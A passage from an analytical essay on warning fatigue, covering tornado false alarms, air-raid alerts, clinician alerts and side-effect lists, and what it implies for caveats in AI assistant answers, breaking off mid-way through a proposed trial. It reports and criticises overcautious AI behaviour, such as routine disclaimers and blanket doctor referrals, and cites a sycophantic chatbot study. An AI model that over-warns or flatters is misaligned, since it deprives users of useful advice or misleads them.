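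These rates of decline come from people looking at hundreds of pictures a day in a scanner, so they can't be applied to everyday life. But habituation may start early. In *Your Memory is Working Against You*, Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues (2016) also tracked people's eyes and found that habituation set in after only a few exposures to a security warning.

### Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf effect

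The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore warnings because earlier ones proved false. Unlike habituation, it can be a sensible response, as it was for people whose browsers kept showing false warnings about their connections.

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area while the warning is in force. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a severe storm what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm rates over three years were less likely to have protected themselves. For each additional 10 percentage points in that rate, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower.

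Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The sample doesn't seem to have been too small to detect one. A calculation from the paper's odds ratios and p-values shows that its results are compatible with a drop of at most about 6% in the odds for every 10 points, which conflicts with the earlier estimate.

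Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent storm, while Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado, which people may have remembered less well. In the Southeast, false alarms made up an average of 87% or 88% of warnings in participants' counties. A rise from 85% to 100% may matter less than a rise from 50% to 75%, because at 85% people already expect most warnings to be wrong.

But people didn't think false alarms were that common. People in the Southeast guessed that only 39% of warnings were false alarms. In the other survey, 65% of people rated how often false alarms happened in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. This counts against the cry-wolf explanation, since people can't easily have lost faith because of false alarms they didn't think had happened. They may have learned from experience without being able to estimate the rate, or the counties may have differed in some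 other way that affected responses. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about their result.

Casualty records support the cry-wolf effect. According to Lim and colleagues, Simmons and Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas of the United States where false alarms were more common, after allowing for factors such as the tornado's strength and how much notice people had. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they don't show whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.

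People may forgive a false alarm if they think the danger was real. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define "false alarm", 41% described a reasonable forecast that didn't come true, while 35% described a warning issued without good cause. People in the Southeast said they felt much more relief and gratitude when a tornado warning turned out to be false than while it was in force, and no more anger.

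### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

People can also tire of warnings about a danger they know is real. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. In the first months, movement rose sharply within minutes of an alert, but from July to September it rose much less.

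The researchers checked other explanations for the weakening response. The phones' altitude readings showed no sign that people were sheltering underground nearby. The response weakened almost identically among people who were away from home, so staying indoors behind two walls, as the government advised, didn't seem to explain it. False alarms didn't seem to explain it either, because the response weakened about as much in places where fewer recent alerts had been false. It weakened more where people had spent more time under alert in the previous three weeks.

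Van Dijcke and colleagues call this alert fatigue. An air-raid siren is hard to overlook, so people may have heard every alert and decided that they couldn't keep interrupting their sleep and work. If so, this was different from the students' habituation, and a new sound would not have helped much. The response was about 50% larger when alerts coincided with nationwide warnings about credible intelligence on Russian plans, so people could still react strongly when they had an extra reason to.

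The researchers estimate that, even with alert fatigue, people's responses prevented casualties equal to 35% to 45% of the number that occurred. They also estimate that another 8% to 15% of the observed casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. Both estimates assume that moving after an alert protected people, but a link between movement and casualties can't prove that it did.

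### Alerts to doctors

Doctors dismiss most of the alerts on their computers, often with good reason. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

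Each extra reminder per visit went with a 30% lower acceptance rate, the share of reminders that clinicians accepted. The rate was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

If the extra reminders caused that drop, adding more of them would soon become pointless. Suppose a clinician accepts 30% of reminders when there is one per visit. If each further reminder cuts that rate by 30%, the clinician would accept 21% with two per visit, about 15% with three and 10% with four. Over 100 visits, that comes to 30 accepted reminders with one per visit, 42 with two, 44 with three and 41 with four, so the fourth reminder would reduce the total. The real effect may be smaller, because the researchers compared different clinicians and did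 not add reminders at random.

Repeated reminders may fail because the clinician has already made a decision. Clinicians dismissed 88% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient if they had dismissed it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. A doctor who knows that a patient had a flu jab at a pharmacy is right to dismiss a reminder to give one every time it appears, so a low acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean patients are missing care.

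Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each and found no evidence that clinicians tired of a particular reminder as it got older. Acceptance fell after an early peak only for the flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

This seems to contradict the app experiment, possibly because the clinicians were already getting thousands of reminders a year. A new one in the same format may never have seemed new to them. Six reminders are also too few to settle the question, and in a trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

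Removing irrelevant alerts may make people slightly more likely to heed the rest. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where pharmacists dismissed 93% of drug alerts before irrelevant ones were retired and 86% afterwards. Some of that drop is automatic, because removing alerts that pharmacists would have dismissed anyway lowers the rate even if they treat the remaining alerts the same way. The same may be true of the improvement after Chrome stopped repeating warnings that people had already overridden.

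Hospital staff can also give up on alerts altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients' vital signs, covers 48 studies of alerts. Thirty of them found mainly negative effects, and in some hospitals staff deliberately turned alarms off. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, some clinicians felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A lack of complaints about a warning may therefore mean that people have stopped paying attention to it.

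### A serious warning among trivial ones

Adding accurate warnings about minor risks can make a serious danger seem milder. Sivanathan and Kakkar tested this in six experiments with 3,059 Americans (*The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, 2017). In the largest, 804 people listened to a real advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full advertisement, and half heard a version that left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe.

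The table gives average severity ratings, from 1 to 7, in five of the experiments.

| Drug and format | Serious and minor side effects | Without the minor ones |
|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio advertisement | 5.43 | 5.62 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 4.09 | 4.41 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 5.33 | 5.74 |
| Concerta, advertisement text | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| Xylopinol (an invented drug), short description | 5.52 | 5.85 |

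All the differences were statistically significant but fairly small. The combined difference was 0.285 standard deviations, so the average person who saw the full list rated the side effects as less severe than about 61% of those who saw the shorter list did.

Sivanathan and Kakkar think people average the dangers when they should add them up. Suppose someone scores liver damage and suicidal thoughts at 9 out of 10 each, and dry mouth at 2. Adding dry mouth to the list raises the total from 18 to 20 but lowers the average from 9 to about 6.7. Distraction is a less likely explanation, because people who heard the full Cymbalta advertisement remembered more of the serious side effects than people who heard the shorter one.

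In the experiment with the invented drug, a third group saw the full list with the serious side effects in larger, bold red type. Their average rating was 5.84, almost the same as that of the group that saw only the serious side effects. The researchers suggest that the emphasis may have stopped people from averaging, but red type may also make any list look more alarming. Showing another group the serious side effects alone, in the same red type, would have helped to separate these explanations.

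The experiments measured opinions about drugs, and nobody had to decide whether to take one. Listing the minor side effects had no significant direct effect on how attractive people found the drugs. The researchers found only an indirect link. People who saw the full list rated the side effects as less severe, and people who gave lower severity ratings tended to like the drug more.

### What might carry over to AI caveats

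Someone who asks an AI assistant ten questions a day, and gets a caveat with every answer, will see more caveats in eight days than Vance and colleagues' students saw warnings in three weeks. Bo and colleagues' crowdworkers saw their disclaimer only four times, and the researchers doubted that its effect would last. The idea that people tire of AI caveats is therefore inferred from research on phone warnings, sirens and hospital computer alerts.

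The inference that warnings lose their effect with repetition is strongest for the line under the text box, because it never changes. But that line may have little effect to begin with, since ChatGPT's standard reminder made no detectable difference to readers' beliefs even when they saw it only once.

Caveats inside an answer vary more, which might slow habituation. But rewording a sentence at the end of an answer is a much smaller change than the colours and animations in the app experiment. Users could also skip a specific warning, such as one about bleeding, if it appears where the assistant usually puts routine advice. The students overlooked dangerous permissions in a familiar box even though the list was different each time.

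The general reminder that "AI can make mistakes" also becomes a worse guide as assistants improve. If the error rate falls from one answer in ten to one in a hundred, users go from seeing ten reminders for every error to seeing a hundred. The reminder is still true, but a user who has checked 30 answers and found nothing wrong has good reason to stop checking.

Users could come to distrust accurate warnings about specific dangers in the same way. Suppose 2 in 100 people who ignore a warning about mixing two drugs are harmed. The other 98 may conclude the assistant was exaggerating, although it was right to warn all of them. The tornado surveys suggest that people might be more forgiving if they understood that the danger was real and they had been lucky, but neither survey tested this.

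Listing minor risks beside a serious one could make the serious one seem less serious, even the first time someone reads the warning. An answer about ibuprofen and warfarin might list serious bleeding with heartburn and dizziness, much like the drug advertisements in Sivanathan and Kakkar's study. It is less clear whether "I am not a doctor" or "AI can make mistakes" would also weaken the warning, because the study mixed dangers only with other dangers. Even if those sentences don't make bleeding seem less serious, they give the user more to read before reaching the warning about it.

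## When and how often should an AI assistant add a caveat?

An AI assistant should add a caveat when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the harm of deterring users from following good advice, taking up their time and making them less attentive to later warnings. Under this rule, an assistant would give specific warnings about serious dangers, write safe steps into its instructions and use few routine disclaimers. The main objection is that people may assume an answer without a warning is safe. No trial seems to have compared these policies with each other, so the support for the rule comes from arithmetic and from evidence about its separate parts.

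### Weighing a caveat

Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant gives 10,000 users one answer each, and that 50 of them would be harmed by following it, either because the answer is wrong or because it is right for most people but dangerous for them. If adding a caveat to every answer protects 10% of those 50 users and leads 2% of the other 9,950 to reject good advice, it prevents 5 harms and causes 199 users to miss out on good advice.

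If 10% of the answers were dangerous, the same caveat would prevent 100 harms and lose 180 good outcomes.

In both cases, the caveat prevents more good outcomes than harms, but a harm is often much worse than a lost good outcome. At a risk of 0.5%, the caveat is worthwhile only if one harm is at least as bad as about 40 lost good outcomes (199 ÷ 5). At a risk of 10%, a harm needs to be only 1.8 times as bad as a lost good outcome.

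The general rule is to add a caveat when

p × s × H > (1 − p) × d × G + c

Here p is the chance that following the answer would cause harm, s is the share of people at risk whom the caveat saves, and d is the share of everyone else whom it deters. H is the cost of one harm, G is the value of one good outcome, and c is the cost per answer of reading time and lost attention. Leaving out c, the invented caveat is worthwhile above these levels of risk:

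| How bad one harm is compared with one lost good outcome | Lowest risk that justifies the caveat |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 16.7% |
| 10 times as bad | 2.0% |
| 100 times as bad | 0.2% |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.02% |

Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely for a real answer, but severity matters as much as probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal bleed can justify a warning, even though a one-in-ten chance of a dry cake probably doesn't.

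Better wording changes the result too. If a specific warning saved half the people at risk and deterred only 0.2% of the others, it would prevent 25 harms and lose 20 good outcomes at the original risk of 0.5%. The warning would then be worthwhile even if a harm were no worse than a missed benefit. A caveat can also make deterring people less harmful by referring them to someone who can check the answer. Someone who phones a pharmacist and gets the same answer loses ten minutes, which is much less than they would lose by giving up on a useful medicine.

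Reading time is usually a minor drawback. If a caveat takes three seconds to read, 10,000 of them take a little over eight hours, or 100 minutes for each of the five harms prevented. That time is well worth spending if the harm is internal bleeding.

Lost attention could be a bigger problem, because people tend to respond less to warnings as they see more of them. Suppose the same users later get 100 warnings about serious dangers, which would normally prevent 30 harms. If the warnings prevent only 25 because users have got used to skipping routine caveats, the five additional harms offset the five that the routine caveats prevented.

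### Four policies on four questions

A developer can put a permanent footer under every answer, or add a caveat to every answer in a sensitive field such as health or money. The assistant can instead add a caveat only when the user's plan involves a danger or the answer's accuracy is in doubt. It can also write the precaution into the instructions as a step.

The table leaves out the footer, which never changes, and shows what the other three policies might produce.

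| Question | Every answer in the field | Triggered by danger or doubt | Safe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin? | "Consult your doctor." | "Together they can cause serious bleeding." | Ask a pharmacist for a safer painkiller before taking anything. |
| How do I replace a light switch? | "Hire a qualified electrician." | "If your wires don't match this description, stop." | Turn off the circuit, then use a voltage tester to check that it is dead. |
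| Should I put my savings into one company's shares? | "This is not financial advice." | "If the company fails, you could lose all of it." | Set aside the money you will need soon before deciding how much to invest. |
| How do I make chilli from dried kidney beans in a slow cooker? | Usually none | "Undercooked kidney beans can make you very ill." | Soak the beans and boil them hard before they go into the slow cooker. |

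On the drug question, the triggered warning is clearly the best of the caveats, because it also answers the question. It applies however confident the assistant is, because combining ibuprofen with warfarin is dangerous. The choice is harder when a user asks how much ibuprofen to take for a sore back and doesn't mention warfarin. The assistant could ask what else they take, or write "Don't take this if you are on a blood thinner." That sentence should deter few people who could safely take ibuprofen, because they can see it doesn't apply to them.

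For the wiring job, the safe step matters most. Someone following the instructions will reach "turn off the circuit" before touching a wire, and that step removes most of the danger. Safety specialists prefer such measures to signs for this reason. The triggered warning covers what the assistant can't see, such as old or unusual wiring. "Hire a qualified electrician" is good advice for a beginner or where the law requires it, but it costs a competent person money and doesn't help someone who has already decided to do the job.

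For questions about investments, the size of the possible loss is a better reason to add a caveat than the assistant's uncertainty. A warning is more useful to someone investing next year's rent than to someone investing a small part of their savings. Nobody knows whether a company's shares will rise, so an assistant that added a caveat whenever it was unsure would add one to every forecast, and users would learn nothing from the caveats.

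Most recipes need no caveat. The wrong amount of baking powder in a scone recipe wastes an afternoon, and a warning about it wouldn't help the reader. For the few dangerous ingredients, the precaution can be included as a step in the method. A triggered warning is useful when the user mentions something that changes the risk, such as a guest's nut allergy.

### The cost of warning across a whole field

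In medicine, AI assistants already come close to adding a caveat to every answer. In the study by Reis, nearly all the answers told the user to see a professional, although about a third of the questions were low-urgency, meaning online advice was enough at first.

By the study's counts, at least 177 of the 308 answers to low-urgency questions (57%) plainly told the user to see a doctor. Only 135 of all 908 answers did not, and four of those were answers to high-urgency questions, so at most 131 were answers to low-urgency ones. The true share could be lower than 57%, because an AI model scored the answers, and doctors who scored a sample more often chose the milder category, advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist.

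Being told to see a doctor gave users little idea of how urgent their problem was. Advice to go urgently was given much more selectively, appearing in only about 5% of answers to low-urgency questions. Users would have more to act on if an assistant saved "see a doctor" for people who needed one and "go now" for emergencies.

Reis considers a generic disclaimer or referral the minimum standard for a medical answer, but warns that cautious referrals could lead people to overuse health care. The paper cites an experiment with voice assistants and similar systems in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. This helps people who need one, but those who don't lose time and perhaps money, and may take an appointment from someone else.

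Another unknown is how careful people already are with AI answers on sensitive subjects. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely people examine AI answers on different subjects. If people already take more care over medicines than over recipes, a general caveat on every medical answer would add less caution than developers expect.

Triggered caveats could deter far fewer people from following good advice. Suppose the assistant adds a caveat to only 300 of the 10,000 answers in the example, including 40 of the 50 dangerous ones. If the caveat works as before, it prevents 4 harms and deters about 5 people from good advice, whereas a caveat on every answer would prevent 5 harms and deter 199 people.

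### How often to repeat a warning

One warning about a given danger is usually enough in a conversation, provided it comes before the user acts. People who heeded it are already safe, and many of those who ignored it have made up their minds. Doctors rejected nearly nine in ten repeats of a computer reminder they had already dismissed for the same patient. A repeat takes as long to read as the original, so it is worth including only if it reaches people the original didn't.

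An AI assistant can repeat a caveat when the user reaches the dangerous step long after reading the first warning. For example, if someone asks about cleaning products, chats about tiles for half an hour and then asks how much bleach to use, the assistant should repeat its warning about mixing bleach with other cleaning products.

A warning that adds new information isn't really a repeat. Suppose a user who mentioned warfarin earlier asks about a cold remedy, and the assistant points out that this product also contains ibuprofen. The danger is the same, but the user may not have known that the remedy contained ibuprofen.

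Assistants that remember earlier conversations can do this across weeks. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest rules include a section on how its models should use past chats and memories. Memory could also help an assistant leave out a caveat, for example when the user is a pharmacist or has already discussed the risk with a doctor. But memories go out of date, and people ask questions on behalf of others. A pharmacist asking about a child's fever may be asking as a worried parent, so the assistant should be slower to drop a warning about a serious danger than to add one.

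### When no warning looks like a promise

Adding caveats to only some answers can make the others seem safer than they are. In research on news, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people judged false headlines without one to be more accurate. They called this the implied truth effect. Readers may have assumed that someone had checked the unlabeled headlines too.

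Something similar may happen with AI answers. The medical trial by Kim, Liao and colleagues showed a small difference in this direction, but it could be due to chance.

Whether selective caveats would do more good than harm depends mostly on how many dangerous answers the assistant catches. Suppose that a caveat stops 10 in every 100 people who get a dangerous answer from following it, and that the lack of a caveat leads 4 in every 100 to follow a dangerous answer they would otherwise have questioned. If the assistant catches 40 of 50 dangerous answers, it prevents 4 harms and adds 0.4. If it catches only 10, it prevents 1 and adds 1.6, which leaves users worse off than with no caveats at all. Under these assumptions, the assistant has to catch about 29% of dangerous answers to break even.

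Extra trust can also do good, because most answers without a caveat deserve to be followed if the assistant is nearly always right. In the same example, about 9,700 good answers would carry no caveat, so an increase of 4 points would lead nearly 390 more people to follow good advice. That benefit could justify a small fraction of one extra harm on average, unless the harm were as serious as a death.

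An assistant could reduce the false reassurance by stating what it has checked and what it doesn't know, as in "I looked for interactions between these two drugs, but I don't know what else you take." This works only if the assistant did look. A footer might also do more good if it included a reminder that an answer without a warning can still be wrong. No trial seems to have tested either wording.

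### The case for a caveat on every answer

Putting a caveat on every answer would remove the problem, since no answer would lack one. It would also be easy for the developer, who would have to write only one sentence and wouldn't need software to judge the risk.

A universal caveat also reaches first-time users, who may learn the most from it. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, because they were more likely to see it as magical. These people may therefore be the least likely to check for errors, which they are also the least able to spot, but researchers have not yet tested whether this receptivity makes them rely on AI more.

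The biggest advantage of putting a caveat on every answer is that it doesn't depend on the model detecting its own mistakes. A caveat triggered by uncertainty can't appear on a confident mistake, which may be the kind most likely to fool people. Blanchard and colleagues describe one way to measure uncertainty, called semantic entropy, which can detect invented answers without an outside source to check them against. Software generates several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ. Wide disagreement suggests that the answer is invented, but the method would miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

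These are good reasons to have some universal caveat, but they don't show that it changes what people do, and trials of general reminders offer little evidence that it does. A caveat that users ignore does little harm but protects nobody, and if users took it seriously on every answer, many of them would be less willing to follow good advice.

The argument about confident mistakes also applies only to caveats triggered by doubt. An assistant can warn about bleach, mains electricity or warfarin every time the user's plan involves them, even when it is sure of its answer. Confident mistakes about other matters would still reach the user without a warning, and for those a link to a good source probably helps more than another sentence of doubt.

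New users could get a fuller explanation at the start and only the footer after that. They would learn what kinds of mistakes the assistant makes without having to reread the explanation with every answer. Ayre and colleagues tested short lessons, and their results suggest that people can learn which health questions are riskier to ask, at least when they have to spend time on the lesson.

### What developers' own rules ask for

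OpenAI's written rules support specific warnings more clearly than routine disclaimers. The company publishes them in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and released a new version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the spec's five core values. Among them are minimising harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and honesty, which includes being truthful about its uncertainty. OpenAI also wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

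*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that shows how these values might apply to a warning. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences", but not to treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. On the warfarin question, that means explaining the risk of bleeding and leaving the choice to the user. Unlike "consult your doctor", this kind of warning gives people a reason to change their plans.

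According to Constantin, most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI has also dropped most of its guidance on style. A user who finds disclaimers tedious can therefore probably ask for fewer, which is consistent with the evidence on repetition.

Someone who asks for short answers may also lose the warnings that matter. OpenAI (2025) has a principle that should prevent this. In the October 2025 version, it promised that people using its own products, such as ChatGPT, would have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Mowshowitz reports that the group of principles containing this one did not change in the new version. Under this principle, an assistant asked to be brief could drop "I am not a doctor" but would have to keep the sentence about bleeding.

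According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. Stating a limit is useful if the limit affects the answer. For example, someone replacing a switch learns what to check from "I can't see what is in your fuse box" but learns nothing about the job from "I am an AI."

Anthropic relies more on the model's character. It trains its Claude models using *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for them. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. But the difference may matter less for caveats than it sounds, because OpenAI is also asking its models to use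 more judgement. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

The decision to add a caveat is well suited to case-by-case judgement, because it depends on the danger, the user and what they have already read. But relying on judgement makes a developer's policy harder to check. Anyone can test whether an assistant adds a fixed sentence to every medical answer, whereas reasonable people may disagree about whether a particular answer needed a warning.

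The models are less selective in practice than these documents might suggest. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 advised nearly every patient who asked about mental health to see a professional. This amounts to a caveat on nearly every mental health answer, though it may be sensible for many of the questions. The audit came before OpenAI's October revision, and the company admits that its models do not yet fully follow the new version.

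Models have also fallen short of earlier rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average but did worse on some, including the rule about regulated advice. Regulated advice normally requires a licence, as with medical or legal advice. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so its score is weak evidence about current ones.

### Where liability and user protection pull apart

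A company that wants to avoid lawsuits has reason to add more caveats than its users need. In the example with a risk of 0.5%, a caveat on every answer prevents 5 harms and loses 199 good outcomes. The 45 people who are still harmed might sue, but the company could tell the court that it had warned them. The 199 people who miss out are unlikely to sue, and most will never learn what they missed, so a company that counts only the cases that could reach a court would see almost no downside to the caveat.

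Legal concerns also affect how caveats are worded. A lawyer may prefer a general disclaimer, which covers every possible error, to a specific warning about bleeding. But the specific warning is more useful to users because they can act on it.

In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI listed preventing serious harm to users and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as separate goals, and noted that its goals can conflict. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of medical AI, denied rumours in 2025 that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. Singhal said that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for expert advice but could still help people understand such topics. This position tries to serve both goals by limiting what the company promises without keeping useful information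 from users.

The record so far suggests that general disclaimers don't give strong legal protection, which makes the conflict less sharp. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers who filed documents with citations invented by AI. The courts treated these as failures to check, although the risk was well known. One public database had recorded 1,434 cases involving AI hallucinations worldwide by May 2026. These lawyers had a professional duty to check their work, so the cases don't show how a court would treat a developer or an ordinary user.

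Advertising can also weaken a disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues point out that when a company promotes its AI as reliable, it encourages people to skip the checking it asks for in its disclaimer. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission completed a case against DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. The company had to pay $193,000.

Specific warnings can serve both purposes. In *Walters*, the judge noted ChatGPT's warnings about the answer at issue. A developer that also wants a general disclaimer, or must display one by law, can put it in the footer. Users lose little by ignoring it there, and the assistant can limit the warnings in its answer to those users need to read.

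## How can the effect of a caveat be measured?

The most reliable way to measure a caveat's effect is to show it to randomly chosen users and compare their behavior over several weeks with other users' behavior. Surveys of trust or intentions are much cheaper, but they can make a caveat look more effective than it is. A trial would need more than 10,000 users in each group to detect a modest fall in a rare harmful action. A large developer could run a trial of that size, but none seems to have published one.

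### From noticing to harm avoided

Caveats are meant to prevent harm, so an outcome is stronger evidence the more directly it measures harm. The table ranks seven outcomes from weakest to strongest.

| Outcome | One way to measure it | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Track users' eyes | They looked but didn't read |
| Recall | Ask what the caveat said | They remembered it and ignored it |
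| Trust | Ask for a rating | They trusted the AI less but still followed it |
| Stated intention | Ask what they plan to do | They never did it |
| Checking | Log visits to sources | They checked and missed the error |
| Decision | Find out what they did | They rejected good advice |
| Harm avoided | Count injuries or losses | Other users lost out by rejecting good advice |

Harm is the strongest outcome to measure, but it is often too rare to use. If 0.2% of users come to harm and a warning lowers that to 0.15%, a trial would need about 110,000 users per group to detect the change reliably. The user's decision is usually the best practical measure. The weaker outcomes can still help explain why a caveat failed. For example, if nobody saw the caveat, better wording won't help much. But researchers should name their main outcome in advance, or they could measure all seven and report whichever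 one changed.

Trust can be measured with one question, so it is tempting to measure it instead of behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a banner that also said this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

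Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the warning and the kind of trust. Neither warning significantly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends.

The gap between trust and influence is less certain than the title suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, but the true effects could be as large as about 0.2, which would match the effect on trust. The evidence on making amends is stronger, because the longer warning barely changed people's intention to make them and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 0.09. The researchers asked only what people thought they should do, and didn't find out whether anyone apologised.

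### Intentions and actions

Intentions usually change more than behaviour does. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person therefore scored higher than about 75% of the comparison group on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour.

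Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, describe two later meta-analyses that found similar gaps between intentions and behaviour. In one, on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15. In the other, on exercise and diet, intentions rose by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41. Across all three meta-analyses, behaviour changed between a third and two-thirds as much as intentions. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of flu vaccination in Hong Kong, cites an estimate that about 47% of people who intend to act fail to do so.

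Halving every survey result would not reliably give the effect on behaviour. These meta-analyses included only experiments that had changed intentions, so they probably included some in which chance had exaggerated the change. Treatments can also affect behaviour other than by changing intentions. In 15 further experiments that Webb and Sheeran examined, intentions hardly changed (0.07), but behaviour still rose by 0.20.

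The gap between intention and behaviour probably also depends on how hard the action is. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict behaviour less well when a goal is difficult or when people live in more deprived circumstances. Someone who can't afford a morning off work may intend to see a doctor and never go. A survey of intentions could therefore overstate the effect of a referral most for the people who find it hardest to get care.

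Intentions are still useful for choosing what to test. *Reply to Dablander et al* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) argues that changing behaviour is not the only valid goal of research on climate action, in response to critics who wanted every such study to measure behaviour. It describes learning what changes intentions as a foundation for changing behaviour. A developer with 20 possible warnings could use a survey to find the two that change intentions most, then test whether those two change what people do.

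### Claimed and logged checking

People also report more checking than researchers record. In their trial of medical answers, Kim and colleagues asked participants whether they had based each decision on their own reading of the linked sources, and logged whether they clicked a link. Depending on the group, participants said they had used the sources for 64% to 72% of the answers but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%.

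Exaggeration may explain some of the excess, but not necessarily all of it. One participant said that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right. This is a weak form of checking that click logs don't record. Researchers should therefore log clicks and also ask people what they read, and treat the two as separate measures.

To measure a caveat's effect, researchers can look at users' skepticism, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance. Blanchard and colleagues separate the two kinds of verification because a click shows only that someone tried to check. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a user that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Researchers could ask how likely the user thinks the answer is to be wrong (skepticism), log whether they open a source (attempted verification), ask what they found there (successful verification) and find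 out whether they took the ibuprofen (reliance).

In Blanchard and colleagues' table of 18 studies, all 18 focus on reliance, six on verification and two on skepticism. None covers all three. When a warning fails in one of these studies, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, didn't bother to check the answer, or checked and found nothing wrong.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right half the time, and used a browser extension to record the pages they visited. People who opened more ordinary web pages were not significantly more accurate, although people who consulted more AI sources were. A caveat that doubled the number of web searches in this experiment might therefore not have improved anyone's answers. The researchers deliberately chose questions with confusing or conflicting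 sources, so searching may work better on easier ones.

### Why less reliance is not enough

A fall in reliance can be good or bad. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 users, 900 of them correctly, and 80% of users follow its advice whether it is right or wrong. Adding a caveat lowers the number who follow the advice from 800 to 760. If the 40 users who stopped following it had all received wrong answers, the caveat has cut the number of people misled from 80 to 40. If they had all received right answers, 80 people are still misled. The overall reliance rate is 76% in both cases, so it can't show whether the caveat helped.

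Researchers need to know which AI answers were right, as Bo and colleagues did when they measured reliance on good and bad advice separately. Researchers also need to know what users did after rejecting an answer, because a user who rejects a wrong dose and then guesses another wrong dose is no safer.

### A field trial

The closest precedent is a two-week study of 45 frequent chatbot users. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, built a browser extension that sends each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude to a second AI model, which flags problems such as possible invented facts or flattery. The extension recorded its flags without showing them in the first week, then let users see them in the second. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of AI's risks, but this didn't necessarily lead to visible changes in how they used the chatbots.

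That study can't establish what effect the flags had, because everyone saw them in the second week and other things may have changed between the two weeks. Participants could also earn up to $40 for rating the flags, which gave them a reason to read the flags that ordinary users wouldn't have. At a rate of 2%, researchers would expect only about one harmful action among 45 people.

A larger trial could work as follows:

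1. The researchers list about 20 household mistakes that can ruin belongings but are unlikely to injure anyone, such as using vinegar on marble or bleach on wool.
2. They recruit adults who use an assistant for household questions, and randomly assign each user to no caveat, a general reminder or specific warnings for the whole trial.
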